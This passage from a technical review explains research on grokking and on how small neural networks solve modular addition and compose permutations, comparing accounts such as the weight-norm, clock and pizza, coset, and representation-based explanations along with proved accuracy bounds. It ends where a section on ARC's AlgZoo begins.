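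The squared norm shrank by about 0.14% per step. Truong and colleagues compare this with a nominal 0.1% and attribute the difference to AdamW speeding up the contraction. But if weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1%, the squared norm shrinks by about 0.2%. The measured rate is therefore slower than weight decay alone would produce, as expected if the training loss were still keeping some weights large.

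Truong and colleagues also prove that grokking requires the norm to be larger after memorising than after generalising. The proof assumes weight decay, so it does not contradict the finding that some networks grokked without weight decay while their norm rose, and the law does not apply to those networks.

### Architectures that shorten the delay

If growing magnitudes delay generalisation, a network that cannot use magnitude should generalise without delay. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, built a transformer that rescales its running total to length 1 after every addition, so that only the direction carries information, and keeps its logits between −10 and 10. Yildirim trained it on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, with ten seeds. Standard transformers needed 54,160 epochs on average to generalise. The modified one needed 2,400 with weight decay and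 2,480 without, and its training and test accuracy rose together. It still used the Fourier method, since keeping only its five strongest frequencies preserved over 99% of its accuracy.

The delay also disappeared when Yildirim made a separate change, fixing attention so that every token always received a third of it. With this restriction, a standard transformer reached 100% test accuracy with all ten seeds and without a long period of memorisation. One possible reason is that treating both numbers alike effectively gives the network more data, because an example of 3 + 5 also provides the answer to 5 + 3.

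Yildirim connects the rescaling to the delay law by arguing that it removes the difference in norm between the two solutions. The connection is loose, because the law concerns the weights and the design restricts the activations. The design is also not a general remedy for slow training. On composing permutations of five objects, it memorised but did not generalise with any of ten seeds, while standard transformers generalised with eight.

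Such a design changes several things at once. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) separated their effects in 960 runs. The main part ran ten seeds for each of the 16 combinations of four choices: whether to rescale the running total, whether to fix the length of the output weights, whether to multiply the logits by ten, and whether to use weight decay. For the runs with weight decay, the table gives the number that passed 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs and the average time those runs took to do so.

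| Output weights fixed in length | Logits multiplied by | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 2 of 10, 44,100 epochs | 10 of 10, 4,500 epochs |
| No | 10 | 10 of 10, 21,900 epochs | 10 of 10, 2,760 epochs |
| Yes | 1 | 10 of 10, 24,680 epochs | 10 of 10, 660 epochs |
| Yes | 10 | 10 of 10, 9,420 epochs | 10 of 10, 820 epochs |

Rescaling made generalisation 8 to 37 times faster in these comparisons. But networks could grok without rescaling, and rescaled networks never grokked if they had neither weight decay nor output weights of fixed length. Rescaling also changes the size of the logits, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit comes from the spherical geometry or from the output scale. Kumar and colleagues had already found that the output scale controls the delay.

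The speed-up also has limits. A complete version of the design, with some embeddings set to waves in advance, succeeded in only one of ten runs on subtraction modulo 113 and in none on addition modulo 59. It also failed in every run with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers. With two layers, all 25 runs passed 95%, but only 20 were still above that level at epoch 50,000, compared with 23 for the standard design. Hampton and colleagues would have missed these relapses if they had stopped each run when it first succeeded.

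### Symmetry as the driver

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, look for the cause of late generalisation in the task instead of the weights. Addition has two symmetries: a + b equals b + a, and (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). A network that has memorised its examples can still violate these on other inputs. Hwang and Park measured how much a network's predictions differed between expressions that should be equal. Across 20 runs for each task, networks whose violations fell below a certain level reached perfect test accuracy, while the others did not. The embeddings formed their circular arrangement only afterwards. The pattern also appeared in tasks about distances in graphs and comparisons between people.

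This correlation is weak evidence of a cause, because any network that answers every question correctly must respect the symmetries. Hwang and Park ran a better test by adding a term to the loss that penalised violations of the symmetries. Networks then generalised sooner on all three kinds of task, and up to 100 times sooner on modular addition without weight decay.

However, the penalty also gives the network more information, because it extends each training answer to the reversed pair. That experiment trained on 80% of the table, so about 96% of all pairs were either in the training set or had their reversal there. The second symmetry links still more pairs. Since more data shortens the delay, a fairer comparison would add the equivalent pairs to an ordinary network's training set.

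### Which accounts fit together

The weight-norm and efficiency accounts are largely compatible. Efficiency explains why weight decay favours the general solution, and the delay law estimates how long the change takes. The lazy regime can fit with both accounts. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase, in which a network reaches the solution available to its starting features, and a slow phase, in which it keeps fitting the training data while moving towards a solution with better features. Weight decay can start or speed up the slow phase. The symmetry account concerns which solution the network is moving towards, so Hwang and Park can accept that weight decay or output scale affects the timing.

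The accounts conflict when any one is presented as the only cause. In two separate studies, networks grokked while their weight norm rose, so a fall in the norm cannot be necessary. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the norm's causal role as still unclear. Softmax collapse cannot be the general explanation either, since Kumar and colleagues' network for addition modulo 23 grokked when trained with squared error, which involves no softmax. Varma and colleagues accept that their account does not fully explain grokking without weight decay, and suspect that gradient descent has a similar but weaker bias towards efficient circuits.

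They also disagree with *Omnigrok* about why the general circuit develops slowly, and doubt that large starting weights are the reason in arithmetic tasks. Kumar and colleagues' experiments on output scale suggest an explanation for at least one network, the transformer that Nanda and colleagues decoded. It probably started slowly because its features could hardly change at first.

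## Networks that solve modular addition in other ways

Neural networks can do modular addition in more than one way, though most experiments on grokking compare memorisation with a single general method. The transformer that adds modulo 113 does part of its multiplication in attention. Networks without attention also learn the task, so they must multiply another way. Researchers disagree about whether these networks use different algorithms or versions of the same one.

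### Weights written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a formula for the weights of a network that adds modulo p, so the network needs no training. It has one hidden layer, no attention and no biases. It has separate input weights for a and b, and its neurons square their totals instead of applying a ReLU. With w = 2πk/p as before, a neuron of frequency k computes

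(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))²

where the phases φ and ψ are random. Multiplying out the square and applying the standard trigonometric identities gives

1 + ½cos(2wa + 2φ) + ½cos(2wb + 2ψ) + cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ)

The network needs the term in a + b. To extract it, Gromov sets the neuron's output weight for each answer c to cos(wc + φ + ψ). Multiplying the two gives

½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½cos(w(a + b + c) + 2φ + 2ψ)

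Only the first part, which peaks at the right answer, contains neither phase. Every other product contains one, and these products largely cancel when the network adds up many neurons. The same happens in the network that He and colleagues trained, although the phases there are evenly spaced and the phases here are random. Adding up all the frequencies then gives a high score for the right answer and scores near zero for the rest.

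The cancellation improves with more neurons, so a wider network is more accurate. The same weights also solve a² + b² if each number is replaced by its square. For (a + b)², the formula gets only about half the answers right, because the output weights have to recover the sum from its square, and most squares come from two different sums.

Gromov also trained networks of this design and found nearly the same weights as in the hand-built one. In the trained neurons, the output phase was close to the sum of the two input phases, as in the formula. The trained networks needed fewer neurons because training arranges the phases so that they cancel better than random phases do. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that helps to explain the match. A network's margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong one. By the theorem,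 if a network of squaring neurons has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin for the size of its weights, each neuron must have a single frequency and matching phases, and the network must use every frequency.

The cancellation is less complete if the network uses the same input weights for a and b, because φ then equals ψ. Two more terms lose their phases, and the sum for each frequency becomes

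½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c)) = cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c))

The score for the right answer now depends on how far apart a and b are. A similar dependence distinguishes two algorithms that researchers have proposed for transformers.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, which always combined a and b in equal proportions. Both represented the numbers as points on circles, one circle for each frequency, but their logits followed different formulas:

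clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock is the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, in which the network adds the angles of a and b. In the pizza method, the network averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices. The line gives only half the angle of a + b, and the midpoint can fall on either side of the centre. Doubling the midpoint's angle solves both problems, since two opposite directions have the same angle after doubling. Neurons can do this approximately with absolute values:

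|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides never differ by more than 0.17, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as in the toy networks. The pizza method therefore doesn't need attention to multiply anything. Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this test does not explain how the trained neurons double it.

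The method works badly when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The network with constant attention had its main circles at frequencies 3, 17 and 44. The table applies the pizza formula to 14 + 4 = 18, with the three frequencies weighted equally. The last column shows the score for 25, which ties with 11 as the highest-scoring wrong answer.

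| Frequency | Angle between 14 and 4 | Pizza factor | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 177° | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 17 | 43° | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 44 | 165° | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 1.09 | 0.93 |

Frequency 3 alone can't give any answer a score above 0.03, so a little noise elsewhere in the network could change the prediction. Frequency 17 supplies most of the score, and the small contribution from frequency 44 helps separate 18 from 25. A clock with the same frequencies would give 18 a score of 3, the same score it would give the right answer to any other sum.

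The network also had a companion circle at twice each main frequency. At frequency 6, the numbers 14 and 4 are only 6 degrees apart, so their midpoint is far from the centre. This midpoint points in exactly the opposite direction to 18 on the frequency 3 circle, so the network only has to reverse it, not double its angle. With all six circles, the network answered every question correctly. The paper gives two accuracy figures for the three main circles alone, 91.4% and 99.7%. The companions alone reached 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions form early in training to cover the weak pairs, and that weight decay later shrinks them.

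### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the algorithms. The first compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. A pizza network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change has the same effect whichever embedding it is made to. A clock network multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The average similarity between the two responses was 99.4% in networks with constant attention and 33.4% in networks with ordinary attention.

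The second measurement, distance irrelevance, is the average spread of the right answers' logits among pairs with the same a − b, divided by their spread over all pairs. A value near zero means that the distance between a and b accounts for most of the variation, as the pizza formula predicts. The values were 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

The researchers also removed all but one circle from the embedding of the constant-attention network. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with the errors concentrated at particular distances between a and b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the resulting logits, and the clock formula about 75%. This comparison is stronger evidence than the two summary measurements because it tests each formula on every possible answer to every pair.

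To find out how attention affects the choice, they replaced each attention pattern M with

αM + (1 − α)J

where J gives every position the same weight. Setting α to 0 gives constant attention, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary attention. They trained networks with random values of α and widths from 32 to 512. As α increased, the networks changed sharply from pizzas to clocks, and wider networks changed at higher values. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the MLP layer more than it helps attention, since each attention weight remains a single number. They also think that a network can use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others.

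These results cover only the networks whose embeddings passed a test for circular structure. Of the one-layer transformers, 34% passed, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others had embeddings that looked like lines or looping curves when plotted. McCracken and colleagues later found that such curves appear when the two axes of a plot come from different frequencies. This explains the odd plots but perhaps not all the failures, because the test checks each axis separately and two clean waves at different frequencies would pass it.

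### The case for one algorithm

If small changes in design lead networks to learn unrelated algorithms, then decoding one network reveals little about the next. McCracken and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, argue that the networks instead share one abstract algorithm. They found that before the ReLU, almost every first-layer neuron computes

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

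Gromov's neurons square this same sum. They checked how well it fitted 6,000 networks trained to add modulo 59, including ordinary networks and both kinds of transformer, at four widths. In networks with up to four layers, they also replaced the neurons with the fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100% in most training settings. In the later layers of transformers, the fit also had to include waves in a + b.

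They call the shared algorithm the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem finds a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A wave of frequency 11 modulo 66 repeats every six numbers, so its value depends only on the remainder after division by 6, and numbers with the same remainder form an exact group. A prime modulus has no such groups, but each wave still favours a band of possible answers, and the bands from a few different frequencies overlap strongly only at the correct answer. In 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, frequencies that give exact groups were more common than others, as the theory would suggest.

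This description applies to both clocks and pizzas, because it does not specify how a network combines a and b. McCracken and colleagues accept this, and compare the two to different implementations of the same search procedure. Their result is therefore compatible with the differences Zhong and colleagues measured.

Some of the same researchers have since made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, also presented at NeurIPS 2025, argue that clocks and pizzas have the same geometry as well. They give the details in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). For one frequency, they take the totals that all its first-layer neurons compute before the ReLU and treat them as the coordinates of a point. The 59 × 59 pairs then give 3,481 points. If φ = ψ in every neuron,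 the points lie on a flat disc with coordinates

(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb)

which is twice the midpoint in the pizza method. If the phases are independent, the points need four coordinates:

(cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb)

These form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A clock would instead place all pairs with the same sum at a single point on a circle, but neurons of this form cannot produce that arrangement before the ReLU.

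Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two transformers that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples and plotted one frequency group from each. In both groups, including the one from the supposed clock, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation and the points formed a disc. In a network that received a and b through separate inputs, the points needed four dimensions and formed a torus.

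They also compared networks of four designs. The appendix reports 703 of each, although the main text could be read as 703 in total. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most, which lies on the line a = b when the two phases match. They used maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how much the distribution of these pairs differed between designs. The discrepancy was 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17 to 0.29 between the design with separate inputs and each of the others.

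Another test computed each shape's Betti numbers, which count its pieces, loops and enclosed spaces. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. Across 100 seeds for each design and depth, both kinds of transformer usually had discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers. The test can misclassify a ring with a small hole as a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

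That conclusion goes further than their evidence. The disc describes what enters the first layer of neurons, while Zhong and colleagues measured the final logits and how they respond to the embeddings. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated those measurements, the discrepancy between the two kinds of transformer was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.78 for the response to the embeddings, although some individual networks overlapped. They also found that a few neurons in transformers with ordinary attention received waves in a + b before the ReLU, so attention had already done some multiplying, as it does in the transformer that adds modulo 113. The two kinds of transformer seem to share most of their mechanism but differ in how much of the multiplication attention does.

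### Which frequencies a network uses

Networks also differ in how many frequencies they use. Gromov's solution uses all of them, while Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of 56. McCracken and colleagues report that wide networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn all of the roughly p/2 frequencies. They also report that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number, but they do not know why.

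The 512-neuron network that He and colleagues trained to add modulo 23 has one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, and it learned all 11 frequencies. Its evenly spaced phases cancel the neurons' individual errors, as in a majority vote, but the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) remains because a and b share the same input weights. With all the frequencies present, however, the factors add up to the same total for every pair of different numbers. No pair is weaker than another, but two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, also receive high scores. For 3 + 7, the formula gives these scores, up to a common multiplier:

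| Answer | Reason for its score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 + 7 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 4.75 |
| 14 | 2 × 7 | 4.75 |
| Any other | None | −1 |

The right answer leads by 5.75. As the weights grow during training, the multiplier increases, and softmax turns this lead into near certainty.

He and colleagues worked out how frequencies compete within a neuron by analysing training from very small random weights, using all 529 pairs and no weight decay. At first, the neurons hardly affect one another, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron. Each frequency has a wave of size α in the neuron's input weights and a wave of size β in its output weights. The output phase should be twice the input phase, and D is the angle by which it misses. The sizes then grow at these rates:

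rate of growth of α ≈ 2pαβ cos D

rate of growth of β ≈ pα² cos D

Suppose two frequencies start at the same size, with mismatches of 20 and 80 degrees. The cosines are 0.94 and 0.17, so the first grows more than five times as fast. Its lead then widens, because doubling both α and β quadruples the growth rates. Training also reduces the mismatch, but the second frequency usually falls too far behind to benefit. In one neuron the researchers tracked, frequency 7 began with the smallest mismatch and pulled away from the other ten after about 1,000 steps.

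With 512 neurons and only 11 frequencies, every frequency is likely to win in at least one neuron. The proof assumes neurons that square their input, but experiments with ReLU gave similar results. The ReLU neurons also had faint waves at multiples of their main frequency, one-ninth as strong as the main wave at three times the frequency and one twenty-fifth as strong at five times. The same competition might explain why transformers trained with different seeds have different key frequencies, but the proof does not cover embeddings, attention or weight decay.

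### Adding letters in pictures

The networks described so far choose from a list of answers. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained networks to produce the answer as an image in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. They used diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Handwritten letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received two letters and a square of noise, and had to turn the noise into the letter for their sum modulo 23. A separate classifier then identified the letter. The researchers trained on 90% of the pairs and put each pair and its reversal either both in the training set or both in the test set, so the model could not answer a test question by swapping the inputs of a training example.

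In the first experiment, each number always had the same picture. The model grokked, and its attention layer represented the inputs as waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Products such as cos(wa)sin(wb) dominated the summed inputs to the next layer of neurons. The trigonometric formulas for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 87 to 96% of the variation along directions associated with the correct output image.

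Attention had therefore done most of the multiplying before the signal reached those neurons, as in a clock. This is evidence against the view that clocks do not occur naturally, although it comes from a different kind of model. It is less direct than the evidence for the transformer trained on addition modulo 113, because it rests on how well formulas fit the activations rather than on removing parts of the network.

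In a harder version, each number had 256 different pictures. The one-layer model failed to grok, and widening it did not help. Adding an MLP layer before attention allowed the model to grok and reach 94% accuracy on unseen pairs. This layer grouped different drawings of the same letter, so attention received something closer to a fixed symbol for each number.

Kim and colleagues also tested when the model does the arithmetic. Partway through the 50 denoising steps, they replaced the unfinished image with an equally noisy image of a wrong letter. Early in the process, the model could still turn it into the right letter. From step 20 onwards, it only cleaned up the wrong one. Over the same period, the activations became less concentrated on a few frequencies. The researchers measured this spread as entropy, and the point where its rise accelerated most predicted when correction would fail,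 with an R² of 0.84 across several moduli and two sets of characters.

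## Networks trained to compose permutations

In 2023 and 2024, three teams decoded networks of the same design, all trained to compose permutations of five objects, and gave different accounts of what the networks had learned. The clock and pizza dispute, by contrast, concerned transformers with different kinds of attention. Composing these permutations was one of the tasks on which Power and colleagues first observed grokking.

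### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A permutation rearranges a set of objects, and there are 120 permutations of five objects. Composing two permutations means doing one after the other. The order matters, unlike in addition. If three objects start as ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, but the opposite order gives CAB. Below, ab means doing b first, then a.

The permutations form a group. In a group, any two elements combine to give an element of the group, (ab)c equals a(bc), one element (the identity) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo p form a group under addition.

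A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. For example, 24 permutations leave object 5 in place 5, and doing two of these in a row still leaves it there. If we follow each of the 24 with a swap of places 1 and 5, we get the 24 permutations that move object 5 to place 1. A set made by composing every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation is called a coset. There are 25 cosets of the form "object j goes to place i".

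A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that composing permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. If three objects are placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, described by a 2 × 2 matrix. The matrix for swapping the two bottom corners has rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying this matrix by itself gives the identity matrix, just as doing the swap twice changes nothing. Five objects can be placed at five points in four dimensions, all the same distance apart, which gives the 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation.

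The sign representation uses 1 × 1 matrices, assigning 1 to even permutations, which take an even number of swaps, and −1 to odd ones. Both representations are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller ones. The permutations of five objects have seven irreducible representations, the largest with 6 × 6 matrices.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each possible answer c by a trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal:

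score for c = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, an answer one swap away scores 2, and one that puts every object in the wrong place scores −1. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found is a special case.

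The main network had 128 ReLU neurons in one hidden layer and separate embeddings for a and b. Chughtai and colleagues trained it on 40% of the 14,400 pairs, and it grokked. The traces of the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its logits. Its embeddings had room for 120 independent directions but used only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix. Seven neurons followed the sign, 119 followed the standard representation and two never fired.

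The researchers could also read the standard matrix of ab from the activations almost exactly. Removing the directions that encode this matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while guessing gives a loss of 4.79. Replacing the activations with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%.

The evidence was weakest for the multiplication step. The matrix of ab explained only 11.3% of the variation in the standard neurons, while the separate matrices of a and b explained 76.7%. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons could multiply the 1 × 1 sign matrices, but not how they could multiply any others.

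The researchers found signs of the same method in networks trained on seven different groups, but the representations varied from seed to seed, so decoding one network was not enough to list those that others would use. Across 50 seeds for permutations of five objects, the sign and standard representations were the most common. The other 4 × 4 representation and the two 5 × 5 ones appeared less often, and the 6 × 6 one never appeared. The researchers had expected smaller matrices to be more common, but size was a poor predictor of which representations a network learned.

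### Detecting cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks with the same design and examined each neuron's input to the ReLU, which is the sum of one number that depends on a and one that depends on b. In nearly every neuron, each number took only a few values and was the same for all members of a coset. The table shows their example of a neuron that checks whether ab moves object 5 to place 1.

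| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from b, if b moves object 5 to place k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number from a, if a moves the object in place k to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel only if k is the same for both, and then b moves object 5 to place k and a moves it on to place 1. If the neuron fires, ab does not move object 5 to place 1, and the neuron's output weights favour answers that also don't move it there. The ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the neuron misses some cases, but a second neuron with the opposite signs can cover those. With neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can rule out every wrong answer. Every network also had at least two neurons that compared the signs of a and b.

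For most neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total variation. This fit is too close to be luck, even though the researchers picked the best of 156 subgroups for each neuron. When they removed the neurons that did not follow cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits this account equally well. For example, the trace in the standard representation is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. Each such object puts ab and c together in one of the 25 cosets, so counting shared cosets gives the same scores as multiplying matrices and taking the trace, apart from that constant. It is therefore impossible to tell from the logits which method a network uses.

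They found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the 1 × 1 sign matrices. The output weights of neurons that detected the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons that detected cosets of closely related subgroups, the average was about zero, even though these neurons often shared a representation.

### An account that covers both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, accepted both observations about individual neurons and worked out how the neurons combine. Their account depends on the fact that the matrices of a representation can permute a small set of vectors, as the 2 × 2 matrices permute the corners of a triangle. For the standard representation, these are the five evenly spaced vectors u₁ to u₅. The network also has a fixed vector v, and one neuron for each object j and place i:

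activation = ReLU(v·uₖ − v·uₘ)

Here a moves the object in place k to place i, and b moves object j to place m. The numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the table are v·u₁ to v·u₅ for one choice of v. Apart from a common multiplier, the neuron's output weight for c is −1 if c moves object j to place i, and ¼ otherwise.

We can check this with the table's numbers. Whatever a and b are, the 25 neurons cover all 25 combinations of k and m, so their activations always add up to 40. For the right answer, every active neuron has an output weight of ¼, which gives a score of 10. Every wrong answer has a weight of −1 at one or more active neurons and scores at most 7.5. The right answer scores at least 2.5 higher than any wrong answer for every pair of inputs.

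This account fills gaps in both earlier ones by explaining how ReLU neurons calculate the right answer and specifying the numbers that a coset detector should use. It also suggests why networks learn some representations more often than others. A complete set of neurons has one for each pair of vectors, so the standard representation, with five vectors, needs 25 neurons. The other 4 × 4 representation has at least ten vectors and needs at least 100 neurons. The 6 × 6 representation has at least 20 and would need at least 400, more than the network has. Wu and colleagues report that ranking the representations by their number of vectors matches how often Chughtai's networks learned them.

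Stander and colleagues could not explain why each neuron settles on a single representation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that training almost always leads to this specialization in a randomly initialized two-layer network. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied networks that compose a sequence of group elements. They proved that two-layer networks learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. Chughtai's training runs with different seeds all used the same encoding, so the differences between them must have another cause.

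### Why the ablations did not settle it

Stander and colleagues had also changed their networks in ways that should either break a coset detector or leave it working. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are 0 alone and the whole group, so these networks cannot use exact cosets, as opposed to McCracken's looser, approximate ones. The table gives the average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

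| Change | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| Exchange the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.7% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.9% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83% |

Each change had the same kind of effect on both tasks, so the results are weak evidence for cosets in particular. That includes the lower loss with the absolute value, which Stander and colleagues had thought especially informative. ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|, and in Wu's formula the contributions from z cancel across the neurons, so using |z| instead roughly doubles the useful signal. The same would happen in other algorithms with this kind of cancellation.

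Ablations could not distinguish between these accounts because both teams had identified largely the same parts of the network as important. The fraction of variance explained is similarly weak evidence, because two algorithms can produce nearly the same logits.

### Proved bounds on accuracy

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that an incomplete explanation would fail, so they wrote a program that uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The program first builds an idealised copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly, and measures how far the right answer's logit is ahead of the others. Under their own explanation, this lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so one forward pass is enough. The program then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits could differ from the copy's. If the lead is greater than this limit, the real network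 must also give the right answer.

A mistaken explanation lowers the bound, because it produces a copy that is too inaccurate or too far from the real network, but it cannot produce a false guarantee. The researchers applied the test to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

| Method | Average proved accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 14,400 pairs | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Wu's account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
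| Wu's account, the 55 networks that fit it on inspection | 91.7% | – |
| Coset account | 0% | – |

The bound from the researchers' own account was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and zero for the 45 that did not fit the account on inspection. In some of the networks that did not fit, v differed from neuron to neuron, and in others the neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. Yet all 100 networks had passed the earlier tests, which checked that each neuron followed a single representation and was constant on cosets. The researchers learned from the attempted proofs that they did not understand nearly half of the networks. The account fitted a similar share of networks trained on permutations of four objects (52%), but only 22% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

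The zero for the coset account does not refute it. The account did not specify how large the neurons' numbers should be, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst wherever it left something unspecified, and they accept that some of their assumptions may have been too harsh. Their own method also failed to give useful bounds on the loss.

Trying every pair takes about two seconds, so measuring these networks' accuracy doesn't require a proof. The bound is useful for measuring how good the explanation is. To get a high bound, researchers have to say how the neurons work together and account for every difference between the formula and the real weights. The proof takes 0.75 seconds, and the time saved shows that the explanation captures a regularity, although this figure leaves out the work of finding it.

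### Do the networks learn more than the task?

Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had learned to distinguish even from odd permutations, although the training data did not label them as even or odd. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) looked for such by-products without decoding the networks. They trained transformers and simpler networks on modular addition, permutations and the symmetries of regular polygons, then tested for three ideas that mathematicians use to describe groups.

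The first was commutativity, the rule that a + b equals b + a. While transformers were learning addition modulo 100, their answers to a + b and b + a agreed more often than their answers to other pairs with equal sums. Their activations for the two orders were also more similar. But the researchers acknowledge that some of this agreement comes from the transformer's design, because it uses the same embeddings in both positions.

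The networks showed no sign of treating the identity element as special. Accuracy on pairs that included it rose in step with overall accuracy, and the networks could not correctly combine it with an element absent from the training data. The second test is very demanding because the inputs are unrelated labels, so even a network that had learned the rule for the identity would have no trained embedding for the new element.

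Kvinge and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations, to detect whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup. The probes usually did better on real subgroups than on random sets of the same size. In transformers that composed permutations of five objects, the probes could detect the subgroup of even permutations if the network had taken more than 100 epochs to learn the task, but not if it had taken 20 to 50. The researchers suggest that solutions reached through grokking may capture more of the group's structure. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

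By contrast, accuracy on pairs within a subgroup always rose and fell with overall accuracy. This is only weak evidence that the networks ignore subgroups, because a network could learn something about a subgroup without becoming more accurate on pairs within it. Chughtai's main network learned the sign representation by about epoch 250 and the standard representation at about epoch 50,000. Knowing the sign of the answer rules out half of the 120 permutations for every pair of inputs, so it would not make the network more accurate on pairs of even permutations, which form a subgroup, than on other pairs.

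## A 432-parameter network that has resisted decoding

The failed proofs for permutation networks showed that an explanation can pass the usual tests and still leave out much of what a network does. The same problem appears in a set of smaller networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released in January 2026. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes these recurrent networks and transformers, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and were trained on four families of simple tasks. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC's researchers have put substantial effort into explaining one with 432 parameters but have not succeeded.

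The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to decode. The transformer that adds modulo 113 has more than 130,000 weights in its MLP layer alone, but most of its neurons follow one kind of formula. ARC also asks for more than a description of the algorithm.

### Finding the second-largest number

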